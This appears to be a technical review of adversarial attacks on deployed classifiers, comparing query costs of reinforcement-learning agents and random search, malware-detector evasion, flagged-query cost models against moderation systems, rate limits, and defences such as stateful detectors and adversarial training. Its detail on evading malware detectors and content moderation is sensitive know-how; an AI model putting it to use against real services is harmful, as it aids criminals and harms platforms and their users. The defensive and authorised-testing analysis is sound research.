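Domico and colleagues report 1,200 policy updates but not how many queries each one used. They trained the agent with Stable-Baselines3, a free software library whose version of PPO collects 2,048 steps before each update by default. Each step submits one altered picture, so if they kept this default and ran a single copy of the environment, training took 1,200 × 2,048, or about 2.46 million queries. The trained agent saves 18 queries per success, so an attacker would need about 137,000 successes to make up for the training queries. At a success rate of 60%, that means attacking about 228,000 pictures, while the whole CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000.

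The assumption of 2,048 queries per update may be far too low. Stable-Baselines3's source code multiplies the number of steps by the number of parallel environments. The 2025 version of *Adversarial Agents* lists 32 environments and a horizon of 4,096 steps. If the horizon applies to each environment and the revised version kept these settings, each update used 131,072 queries and training used about 157 million in total.

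The averages of 255 queries for the agent and 273 for Square Attack also leave out failed attacks. Counting them favours the agent, which fails less often. If both attacks stopped after 1,000 queries on a picture, a limit chosen here only for illustration, Square Attack would use another 1,083 queries on failures for each success, and the agent would use another 667. The agent would then use about 435 fewer queries per success than Square Attack, instead of 18 fewer.

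The number of successes needed to break even depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Queries per update | Counting successful attacks only | Counting failures at 1,000 queries each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 137,000 | 5,700 |
| 131,072 | 8.7 million | 362,000 |

The range is too wide to tell from the published figures whether training an agent saves queries overall. However, the trained agent's 255 queries are not the full count for an attack, because they leave out the queries used in training. For someone who wants to alter 100 pictures, a fresh search on each would take far fewer queries in total, even using the figure in the table most favourable to training.

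The calculation also somewhat understates the benefit of training, because many training episodes end in an adversarial example, which has some value to an attacker who wants those particular pictures altered. On the other hand, it assumes that the recogniser stays the same throughout. If its owner updates it, the policy could become less effective, and the attacker could have to train again before the policy has saved as many queries as its training used.

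Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period to avoid detection, or train the agent on a substitute model instead. Training on a substitute would use no queries to the target, so even a small reduction in queries per picture would be worthwhile. But the policy would have to transfer from the substitute to the real recogniser, which the test on new pictures does not examine. Building the substitute also takes resources. *Square Attack* makes a similar objection to attacks based on substitute models, whose published query counts leave out the training of the substitute.

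Another reason to train is a higher success rate. If an attacker needs one particular picture to succeed under a tight limit, a rise from 48% to 60% may matter more than a difference of 18 queries. That attacker could instead give Square Attack more queries or several fresh starts, but the published comparison does not show how much of the 12-point gap this would close.

### Other designs that reuse what they learn

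AutoAttacker (Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2019) learns while it attacks, with no separate training phase. Its state combines features of a handwritten digit with the target label and the classifier's scores, and its action is a perturbation of all 784 pixels. The agent attacks 10,000 test digits, taking up to 100 steps on each, and keeps its networks and stored results from one digit to the next.

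It therefore makes almost all of its queries during the test, but the reported averages again cover only successes. In the targeted test where it fooled the classifier on just 6% of digits, successes took an average of 19 queries. Counting the 100 queries used in each failure, it made nearly 1,600 queries per success, more than the genetic algorithm needed. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues raised the limit on each pixel's change from 30% to 40% of its range, targeted attacks succeeded on 44% of digits, with about 140 queries per success when failures are counted. Untargeted attacks under the looser limit succeeded on 73.4% of digits, with about 90 queries per success on the same basis.

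The agent's rapid gain from a looser limit shows that perturbation size matters at least as much here as what the agent learned. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did not compare the agent's results on early digits with those on later ones, which would have shown whether reuse was helping.

A third design gives the agent much less to decide. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) divides a photograph into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and ranks them by how strongly noise in each patch affects the correct label's score. The state contains these rankings, the class scores and the recent history of the distortion. The action is a single number that determines how many of the top patches receive noise and how many lose noise the agent added earlier. The reward is the shift in the scores away from the correct label, divided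 by the increase in distortion.

Removing noise lets this agent correct earlier choices, which Domico and colleagues' agents can do only if the correction brings an immediate improvement. Sarkar and colleagues compare removing noise to replaying earlier moves in a board game without searching through every possible sequence. They trained the agent on 80% of the validation pictures and tested it on the rest. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report a 100% success rate and an average of 169 queries, compared with 401 for Square Attack.

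*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) extends the design to blur, brightness changes and dead pixels, and to targeted attacks. It reports an average of 180 queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, compared with 1,112 for Square Attack.

These counts seem too low to be totals. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2, and the agent needs to know how each one affects the score before it acts. Measuring them separately would take 12,544 queries per step, so an average of 178 or 180 cannot include those measurements. Sarkar and colleagues describe the ranking as a parallel operation that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. Running it in parallel saves time but does not reduce the number of pictures the recogniser has to score. If each patch measurement counted as a query, a 178-step attack would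 take more than two million queries, in addition to those used in training.

A trained agent makes more sense for the recogniser's owner, who can run the model in bulk without paying per query. The owner can use the agent to find weaknesses and produce examples for adversarial training. When Sarkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the agent's examples, SimBA fooled it on 7.8% of test pictures, compared with 99.8% for a classifier retrained on Square Attack's examples. Square Attack still fooled the classifier retrained on the agent's examples 51.6% of the time. An owner with a differentiable network could compute gradients directly, so a trained agent is most useful when the recogniser has no gradient or when the distortions being tested, such as dead pixels, are hard to express as small continuous changes.

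Reuse does not require a full agent. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) keeps Square Attack's random search but trains in advance the rules for choosing each square's size and colour. The positions and the initial stripe pattern remain random. A small neural network predicts the colour probabilities, and a separate learned rule sets the size. Training uses gradients, so it needs a smoothed version of the squares, whose sizes are otherwise whole numbers of pixels. The attack itself uses ordinary squares and requires only query access to the target.

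## Inputs that can only be changed in discrete steps

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by 1% and the result is still a valid photograph. Programs, sentences and network traffic cannot be changed by small fractions, so an attacker has to choose from a list of whole edits, such as replacing one word with another. A single wrong byte can stop a program from running.

The order of the edits can matter. Adding an "s" to the front of "cat" and then deleting the first letter gives "cat" again, but deleting the first letter and then adding the "s" gives "sat". An agent that chooses each edit after seeing the result of the last one is better suited to such problems than to a single photograph, which requires no planning.

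### Edits that leave a working input

Most malware detectors first reduce a program to a list of features, such as counts and yes-or-no properties, and the classifier receives only that list. Even if the classifier has a useful gradient, the gradient describes a change to the features, and there may be no working program with the changed features. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by having the agent choose only from edits that keep the program working.

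*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits a stream of network packets step by step and learns only whether the detector blocked it. The agent loses reward if its edits move the traffic far from the original or disrupt its function. The paper reports a success rate above 96.65% against six detection methods, with at most ten steps.

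### Why a decision tree gives no slope

Suppose a tree scores files using two features, x and y. If x is below 5, the score is 0.9. Otherwise, the score is 0.6 if y is below 3 and 0.2 if not. The detector labels a file malicious if the score is above 0.5.

A file with x = 2 and y = 1 scores 0.9. Raising x to 2.1 or y to 1.1 leaves the score at 0.9, so the slope is zero for both inputs. This is true everywhere except at the thresholds. Someone with white-box access can read the thresholds and see that x must rise by 3 and y by 2, but they can't see which edits to the file would produce those changes.

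A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only those that lower the score can also fail on this tree. Raising y to 3 first does not change the detector's output, so the search would discard a necessary change. If the detector returns only labels, raising x first does not change the output either.

Detectors built from many such trees are still among the best. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same files. Gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, ranked first. They also had the highest robustness score, 0.80 out of 1, against attacks that used a genetic algorithm and up to 500 queries per file. The runner-up, a neural network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.79, but another well-known network of that kind scored only 0.18. Ponte and colleagues attribute the trees' success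 to features that experts designed by hand.

### Sharing credit between two edits

Suppose an agent can make three edits, A, B and C, and makes two edits per episode, possibly the same one twice. The recogniser errs only if the agent makes A and then B, because B alters something that A adds. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible episodes, so a policy that picks each edit with equal probability has a 1 in 9 chance of success.

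The reward R is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only at the end. The probability of an episode is the probability of the first edit times the probability of the second, given the file that the first edit produced. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score-function estimator becomes:

R × [∇log π(first edit | original file) + ∇log π(second edit | edited file)]

Here π is the policy. How an edit changes the file does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient, as the recogniser's slope did.

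The same reward multiplies both terms. Suppose the policy stores one preference for each edit in each situation, all starting at zero, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. After one success and an update with step size 1, the preference for A at the first step rises by 2/3 and those for B and C fall by 1/3. The probability of A rises from 33% to 58%. The probability of B after A rises by the same amount, so the success rate rises from 11% to 33%.

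The estimator credits every edit in a successful episode, so a third edit that did nothing would also become more likely. These errors add noise, but they tend to cancel over many successes because the useless edits differ from one episode to the next. A critic can divide the credit better by estimating how much each edit raises the chance of success. Under the uniform policy, A raises it from 1/9 to 1/3 and earns 2/9, and B raises it from 1/3 to 1 and earns 2/3.

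The policy also has to take the edited file as input. If it drew both edits from one fixed distribution, its success rate would be the probability of edit A times the probability of edit B, which is at most 1/4. With the file as input, it can learn to succeed every time.

### One reward for a whole string of words

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) shared a single reward among many more choices. In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker makes a classifier perform a task its owner never intended. For example, they used a classifier that sorts questions by type to sort surnames by language of origin. A small program turned each surname into a string of English words, and each question type stood for one language.

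The program, which served as the policy, replaced each letter with a word drawn from a distribution that depended on the surrounding letters. The reward was +1 if the classifier's label matched the right language and −1 otherwise, and every word in the string received the same credit. The program drew each word independently of the others, so the problem had only one step even though the output was a sequence.

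Across 15 combinations of classifier and task, the program reached 69% to 95% accuracy using labels alone. Training with white-box access reached higher accuracy in every case, from 84% to almost 100%. Neekhara and colleagues found that the label-only version needed careful tuning.

As a control, the program was also trained with white-box access to untrained networks. It did worse than with white-box access to trained networks, which suggests that it exploits what a classifier has learned. But in three of the 15 combinations, white-box training on an untrained network gave higher accuracy than label-only training on a trained one, so some of the accuracy came from the program itself.

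### The 2018 malware agent

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues ran an early test of sequential editing against a malware detector built from gradient-boosted trees and trained on 100,000 files. The agent received a 2,350-number summary of the current file and could make up to ten edits. Its reward was 10 if the detector classified the file as benign and 0 otherwise.

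Four agents were trained on different kinds of malware, with a budget of 50,000 edits each, and each was tested on up to 200 new files. The baseline for comparison chose at random from the same list of edits.

| Malware | Agent's success rate | Random edits' success rate | Median edits per success, agent | Median edits per success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
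| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| Adware | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With so few files, chance could explain all four differences in success rate. But the agents needed fewer edits in three of the four cases, so they may have learned which edits to try first. The summary they saw also used the same features as the detector, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

Anderson and colleagues then added 1,543 evasive ransomware files from the agent's training to the detector's training data. The same agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight files. They did not retrain the agent against the new detector, so the test does not measure how well the detector would resist an attacker who adapts.

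When ten altered files were run, only eight still worked, although the edits were not supposed to break them. The editing software also left recognisable traces, so the retrained detector may have learned to detect those traces instead of the malware.

### Random edits and learned strategies

Later agents have much higher reported success rates. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) lists two that evaded gradient-boosted trees with 74.4% and 68.64% of files. Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell how much training contributed to such rates. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), random edits evaded a gradient-boosted tree detector 36.88% of the time, and the best trained agent added up to 17 percentage points. Random edits alone thus achieved about two-thirds of the best agent's success rate.

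Random edits do well when many sequences succeed or when the list of edits is short. In the example with three edits, ten random episodes have a 69% chance of including A followed by B. With 50 possible edits and only one successful pair, the chance is 0.4%.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 security papers that use deep reinforcement learning. Fifteen did not clearly show that the agent beat its environment's baseline performance, and another 18 showed this only in part. The reviewers recommend testing random actions and giving every method the same information and edits. In their own malware experiment, random edits already performed well.

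The best evidence of learning comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which followed this advice. *REPLICANT* trained agents against substitute detectors and then tested them on other Android malware detectors that returned only labels. The agent decides when to edit, which edit to make and when to submit the file. It receives a penalty of 1 for each edit and each failed query, and a reward for success at least as large as the total penalty it could incur. Every method could use the same edits and up to 20 queries per file.

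| Test | Trained agent | Random edits | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute of the same type, seven kinds of detector | 96.6% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Substitute of the same type, random forests only | 93.3% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| All 1,764 combinations of substitute and target | 78.8% | 59.4% | 65.2% |

The greedy method ranks edits by how much they lower the substitute's score. It tied with the agent on two linear detectors, where each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, but on random forests it did worse than random edits. This may be because, as in the small tree above, an edit needed to change a forest's decision can lower the score only after another edit.

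Averaged over ten repetitions, the agent beats random edits by 34 points in the first row and 19 in the last, and these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. With substitutes of the same type, it needed an average of only 3.6 queries per file, compared with 10 for random edits. These counts exclude training, which used only the substitutes. The success rates are based on the known effect of each edit on the features, so they hold only if the altered programs would work as intended.

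It is less clear whether the agent learned a strategy for ordering its edits. The edits in this study only add features, so the same set usually produces the same final file in any order. The agent may have learned which edits suit which file and when a query is worth making. McFadden and colleagues did test a bandit agent, which does not plan a sequence, and its success rate was at least 5.6 points lower in every combination. But the two designs also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to shuffle the trained agent's edits, or apply one fixed list to every file, and measure how much the success rate falls.

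The agents could also apply what they had learned to new detectors. McFadden and colleagues took files that had fooled the substitute detector and submitted them unchanged to the target. Of these, 43.3% fooled it, compared with 78.8% for the agent. But the agent had up to 20 queries, while each unchanged file had one, and the agent's success rate was higher only after about three queries.

### Retraining a detector on an agent's outputs

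A single round of retraining, as in the 2018 test, can leave a detector almost as vulnerable as before. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained a separate random forest for each of three malware families and attacked it with a bandit agent. They compared one round of retraining with repeated rounds in which the agent attacked each new version of the detector. The table shows the agent's success rate.

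| Malware family | Before retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, the agent found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before its success collapsed. The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, so the 1.9% for Strab represents a single file. That file took 3,118 queries, and it is the only basis for the claim that repeated retraining multiplies the queries needed for a successful attack by 100.

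The variety of the training examples matters as well. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors over 15 rounds on the outputs of either their agent or the greedy method, then attacked them with white-box versions of both. Against random forests hardened on the greedy method's outputs, the greedy method succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but the agent succeeded 77.4% of the time. Against those hardened on the agent's outputs, the greedy method succeeded 3.7% of the time and the agent 1.9%. The agent had tried many different combinations while learning, whereas the greedy method kept reusing a few.

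Hardening detectors on the agent's outputs lowered their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, the average over all seven kinds of detector fell from 80.4 to 74.8. Random forests lost only 1.5 points.

Owners of tree-based detectors can also harden them without an agent. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained boosted trees on examples from random search, which lowered accuracy by only 0.001, although the same retraining made a random forest weaker against moderate changes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that two robust training methods for random forests consistently helped and added little training time. The choice of features can matter even more. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks on one simple classifier succeeded with every malware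 file when the classifier used a broad standard set of features, but with only 6.5% of files when it used a hand-picked set.

Retraining protects mainly against the edits that the defender knows about. McFadden and colleagues repeated their retraining with only half of the edits. An agent limited to those edits succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose to 91.3% when it could use all of them. A detector that stops most attacks in a test may therefore miss most attacks that can use edits the test left out.

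Routine updates can also undo the protection. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with ordinary new files, the success rate of an agent that never retrained rose from 0.1% to 19.4%, averaged over three years. Adding a round of the agent's outputs to each update kept the rate at 0.6% and slightly improved detection of ordinary malware.

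## What queries cost against a deployed classifier

Researchers who develop attacks usually run the recogniser on their own computers, where they can query it millions of times, see every score and keep the model unchanged. A company that offers a recogniser as a service usually charges for each query and limits how many a customer can send per minute. It may return only labels, or scores for only a few labels, and it can replace the model at any time. If the recogniser is used to catch forbidden material, every query it flags can also count against the sender's account.

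Deployed services also process the input more. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that many attacks rely on changes smaller than one colour step in an ordinary image file, so researchers have to rework them before using them against a real service. Some services also compress the images they receive. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compares SimBA, Square Attack and similar methods on how well their images survive compression, how easily a detector spots them and how visible the changes are. It finds that existing attacks trade some of these measures off against others.

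Other checks usually surround a deployed classifier, and Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise attack papers for treating it as if it stood alone. Facebook's spam classifier, for example, comes after a long series of defences against automation and improper access. Some classifiers have no public interface at all, such as one that detects suspicious access to a hospital's patient records. An outsider would have to guess their verdicts from indirect signs, and an agent that cannot observe the verdict has no reward to learn from.

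### Prices and rate limits

Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection, which names what a picture shows, at $1.50 per 1,000 images. The first 1,000 images each month are free, and the price falls to $1.00 per 1,000 for images beyond five million. Google Cloud also limits each project to 1,800 label-detection requests per minute by default, but customers can ask for a higher limit.

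RIBA needed about 100 queries on average for a small photograph. A search of that length costs at most 15 cents and can finish in just over three seconds under the rate limit. Training Domico and colleagues' agent would cost about $3,750 and take at least 23 hours at the lower estimate of 2.5 million queries, or about $160,000 and two months at the higher estimate of 157 million. Amazon charges somewhat less. A worked example in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* price list gives $2,200 for label detection on 2.5 million images.

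Face-recognition services often have tighter limits. The table uses the default limits for paying customers that *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports, and Google's limit for label detection. The times are minimums, because an agent that waits for each answer before choosing its next query may take longer.

| Service | Limit | 100 queries | 2.5 million queries |
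|---|---|---|---|
| Google, label detection | 30 per second | 3 seconds | 23 hours |
| Amazon, face detection | 25 to 100 per second, depending on region | 1 to 4 seconds | 7 to 28 hours |
| Azure Face | 10 per second | 10 seconds | 2.9 days |
| Face++ | about 3 per second | 33 seconds | 9.6 days |

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* concludes that such limits make large searches slow and expensive. This holds for searches that need tens of thousands of queries per picture, but a search of 100 queries is quick and cheap on all four services. Training an agent is slower and more expensive. A well-funded attacker could still afford it, but it is a poor investment because the 18 queries that Domico and colleagues' agent saved per success are worth less than three cents at Google's price.

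### Why some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the price per query misses the main cost of attacking a security system. They call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to a class that the system is meant to catch, such as sexual images on a social network. An ordinary upload costs the sender almost nothing, but a flagged one can lead to a restricted or closed account. They propose this measure:

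cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number flagged, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag.

Their first experiment counted the flags that existing label-only attacks would raise. They attacked a public ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still assigned the picture its original class. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. These attacks search along the boundary where the label changes, so many of their queries fall on the flagged side. RayS used the fewest queries of the attacks tested, with a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged.

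If 60% of queries are flagged and an account closes after ten flags, the search ends after about 17 queries. RIBA and Square Attack would do worse because they start from the original picture and stop at the first wrong label, so every query except the last returns the original label. If that label is the forbidden one, RIBA's average of 107 queries on small photographs would include 106 flagged queries, but the account would close after ten. RIBA would have used the first five of those ten queries on random perturbations, before it had learned anything.

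Training an agent against such a system is close to impossible. Domico and colleagues' episodes also end at the first mistake, so well over 99% of the training queries would be flagged. At ten flags per account, 2.5 million queries would use up nearly 250,000 accounts, a far greater obstacle than the $3,750 in fees.

Debenedetti and colleagues then built variants of the label-only attacks that make fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. The variants reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the number of extra queries varied widely. Under the maximum norm, their version of RayS roughly halved the flagged queries and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Under the Euclidean norm, the variants made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

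They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries per picture, of which 172 were flagged, and the variant needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The variant made 86 more queries but 93 fewer flagged ones, so it is worth using if the attacker would make about one extra query to avoid a flag. If a platform restricted accounts after seven flags, the original attack would need 25 accounts per picture and the variant 12.

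The trade is much less attractive for HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, under the Euclidean norm. The variant reduces flagged queries on ImageNet from 953 to about 610 but increases unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million, so it saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flag costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. They base this on the published rules of Facebook, which restricted accounts for a day after seven violations but allowed albums of 1,000 photographs, and of Twitter, which allowed 2,400 posts a day. The estimate is rough and its range includes the break-even point, so whether the variant saves money depends on where in that range the true cost lies.

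Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's accounts, though more slowly than flagged ones. They calculate that a million unflagged posts would exhaust the daily limit of about 400 accounts on X (formerly Twitter), while 100 flagged posts would use up only ten accounts. This assumes that the attacker opens a new account each time one runs out instead of waiting a day, but very large numbers of unflagged queries still add up.

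Their framework takes the ratio as an input. If a flagged query costs c* times as much as an unflagged one, the quantity to minimise is:

total cost = N_flagged × c* + N_unflagged

Ordinary attacks are designed as if c* were 1, and the variants by Debenedetti and colleagues as if it were infinite. Salmani and colleagues adapt both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to the actual value of c*. For the boundary search alone, they prove that this reduces the expected cost by a factor that grows with the logarithm of c* + 1. In a test with c* = 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method. For whole attacks, the improvement over earlier methods was at most 40%.

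Even with these improvements, an attack may raise too many alarms to go unnoticed. Eykholt and colleagues call the work on flagged queries a promising first step, but argue that a few hundred such queries are enough to alert a defender. After 50 flags on nearly identical pictures, a security team can tighten its limits, block the sender or study the logs, so the fifty-first flag may harm the attack far more than the first. A formula that weights every flag equally cannot represent this difference. How soon a team notices depends on whether it compares queries across accounts.

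The company behind the commercial detector expects customers to send it sexual images, so it charged the same for every query, whether or not the image was flagged. On a platform that uses such a detector to police its own users, an attacker risks a penalty each time an image is flagged. Results from paid recognition services are therefore weak evidence of how an attack would fare on a moderated platform.

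### Attacks on commercial services

The best-known early attack on a commercial classifier is also the closest to reinforcement learning. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog. The service returned a list of labels of varying length, with scores that were not probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients by trying random directions and weighting each by the resulting score. This is equivalent to using the score-function estimator with a normal distribution centred on the picture.

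"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" reports how many more queries a targeted attack needs when the classifier returns less information. Against a public ImageNet classifier, the median attack took 11,550 queries with every label's score, 49,624 with only the top label's score, and 2.7 million with labels alone. At Google's current price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $4,000 per picture.

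Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries than they did then, at least when any wrong label counts as success. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked four commercial image-labelling services using only the top label. Their search starts from a pattern based on how classifiers typically respond to coarse and fine detail, and does not use reinforcement learning. The table gives results for one version of their attack and for the strongest earlier method, ADBA, when each pixel value could change by up to 5% of its range. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

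| Service | New attack: success | New attack: queries | ADBA: success | ADBA: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% | 19 | 53% | 28 |
| Imagga | 100% | 20 | 83% | 105 |
| Baidu | 90% | 20 | 65% | 26 |
| Tencent | 75% | 20 | 33% | 26 |

With a limit of 10%, the new attack succeeded on at least 97% of pictures on every service and needed an average of 16 queries per picture, which cost less than three cents at Google's price.

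These results probably make the services look weaker than they are. The 5% and 10% limits are about 1.6 times and three times the common limit of 8/255. The services also use very large sets of labels, many of which overlap, so the top label can change without the answer becoming seriously wrong. On a public ImageNet classifier with 1,000 fixed classes, the same attack succeeded on only 39.5% of pictures within 20 queries, and on 97.5% within 1,000.

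*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) made adversarial pictures on a substitute model and sent 60 of them to Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories. It measured how often the correct label lost first place and, as a stricter test, how often it dropped out of the top five. Its method beat four others by at least five percentage points on both measures. The attack doesn't query the service while preparing the pictures, so price, rate limits and flags are hardly an obstacle.

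There is less evidence of criminals using such methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a deployed phishing-page detector, in which the few pages that evaded it used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published attack. Researchers found that the email-security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. They collected enough scores to train a substitute model, which they used to design emails that evaded the original without running a long search on any one email.

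### How well the defences have held up

An owner can make the recogniser's answers less informative by removing the scores, rounding them or adding noise. This badly hinders a reinforcement learning agent, because a reward based on the label alone stays the same until the agent first succeeds. It hinders label-only searches much less, since they can start from a picture the recogniser already gets wrong and work back towards the original. In 2018, withholding the scores increased the number of queries needed for a targeted attack more than two hundredfold. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that withholding them no longer protects much against untargeted attacks that are allowed fairly large perturbations.

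Rate limits like those in the table of services slow down training but not a search of 20 queries. A limit strict enough to stop the search would also stop many ordinary customers. A limit on flagged queries is much more selective, because honest users of a moderated platform rarely trigger it.

**Detection of similar queries.** An agent that attacks one photograph sends many slightly different versions of it, which a system can detect if it stores recent queries. Eykholt and colleagues gave three simple detectors a memory of 50 queries and ran Square Attack 100 times against each, on both an ordinary classifier and one hardened by adversarial training. Without a detector, the attack always succeeded, after 63 queries on average against the ordinary classifier and 72 against the hardened one. The detectors caught the attack before it succeeded in between 66 and 92 of the 100 trials, usually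 after 17 to 34 queries.

Blacklight, the best-known of these detectors, compares short digital fingerprints of the queries. It raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary photographs and voice commands in the same study. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested it on harder material, mixing attack queries with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills that often look nearly identical. The paper's new detector also checks the scores. Scores for camera stills vary independently, whereas an attack's scores drift because each query builds on earlier answers. The table shows averages over five attacks.

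| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| New detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the harmless pictures, so a service that receives few such images would have far fewer false alarms. Even so, a 6% rate would mean 60,000 false alarms per million harmless queries, which is too many to justify closing accounts automatically.

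The new detector's speed may be a bigger problem. It took an average of 20 queries to recognise an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while the attack by Liu and colleagues typically succeeded against the commercial services within 20 queries. The detector would therefore often recognise an attack only after it had succeeded, although it could still help the owner trace the account.

Detectors also do worse against attackers who know about them. In a test by Liu and colleagues with at most 100 queries per picture, Blacklight caught six earlier attacks at least 95% of the time, typically within about ten queries. It never caught a version of their own attack designed with Blacklight in mind. That version fooled the classifier on up to 43% of pictures. Eykholt and colleagues found that an attacker who correctly guessed their detector's settings could succeed almost every time, but only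 by making many more queries. The newer detector withstood one adaptive attack, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would withstand others.

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself harder to fool, so it does not depend on detecting the attacker. With up to 1,000 queries per picture, the attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on at most 22.5% of pictures against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier and 50.5% against a hardened ImageNet one. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 93.1% to 82.6% in the tests by Eykholt and colleagues. As the malware experiments showed, it protects mainly against the kinds of change that the owner included in training. Each update to the classifier can also set back an agent trained in advance, but it hardly affects a search of 20 queries, which takes seconds.

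The defences work best together, because a search that stays within the rate limit can still trigger the similarity detector, and if it doesn't, it still has to fool a hardened classifier. But published tests mostly examine one defence at a time, so it is not known how much protection the full set gives.

### Choosing a method for authorised testing

Owners of some recognisers have a legal reason to test them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include some biometric identification systems, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not prescribe a test, a perturbation budget or an acceptable attack success rate, and leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later.

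NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, a voluntary reference, gives more technical guidance. It notes that stronger attacks have defeated many published defences, and it calls for testing defences against strong attacks that adapt to them. Running only one standard attack against a similarity detector is therefore not enough. Nor is it enough to test a recogniser only with an attack that needs gradients the recogniser does not have, which is why the boosted trees that detect phishing addresses looked robust.

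White-box testing is the best place to start for an owner with a differentiable network. In experiments by Eykholt and colleagues, a white-box attack fooled the ordinary classifier after about seven queries on average, compared with 63 for Square Attack. The owner can also turn off the rate limits and detectors to measure the classifier alone, then turn them back on to measure the whole system. Decision trees need a specialised white-box search or random search.

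Random search is the better choice when a tester has only query access and a modest number of pictures. It needs no training, costs cents per picture, and produces results that are easy to compare with published ones. If the service returns only labels, the tester can use a label-only search instead. A short search is also enough to test how the live system responds, including its alarms and account limits. A training run would trigger the same alarms within the first few dozen queries and yield little after that.

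A substitute model suits a tester who must minimise queries and has data similar to the target's training data. But if the altered pictures do not fool the target, it is hard to tell whether the target is robust or the substitute is a poor imitation.

An outside tester also needs the owner's permission. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may technically have broken the services' terms of use. They paid the normal fees, kept the number of queries low and said they were notifying the companies.

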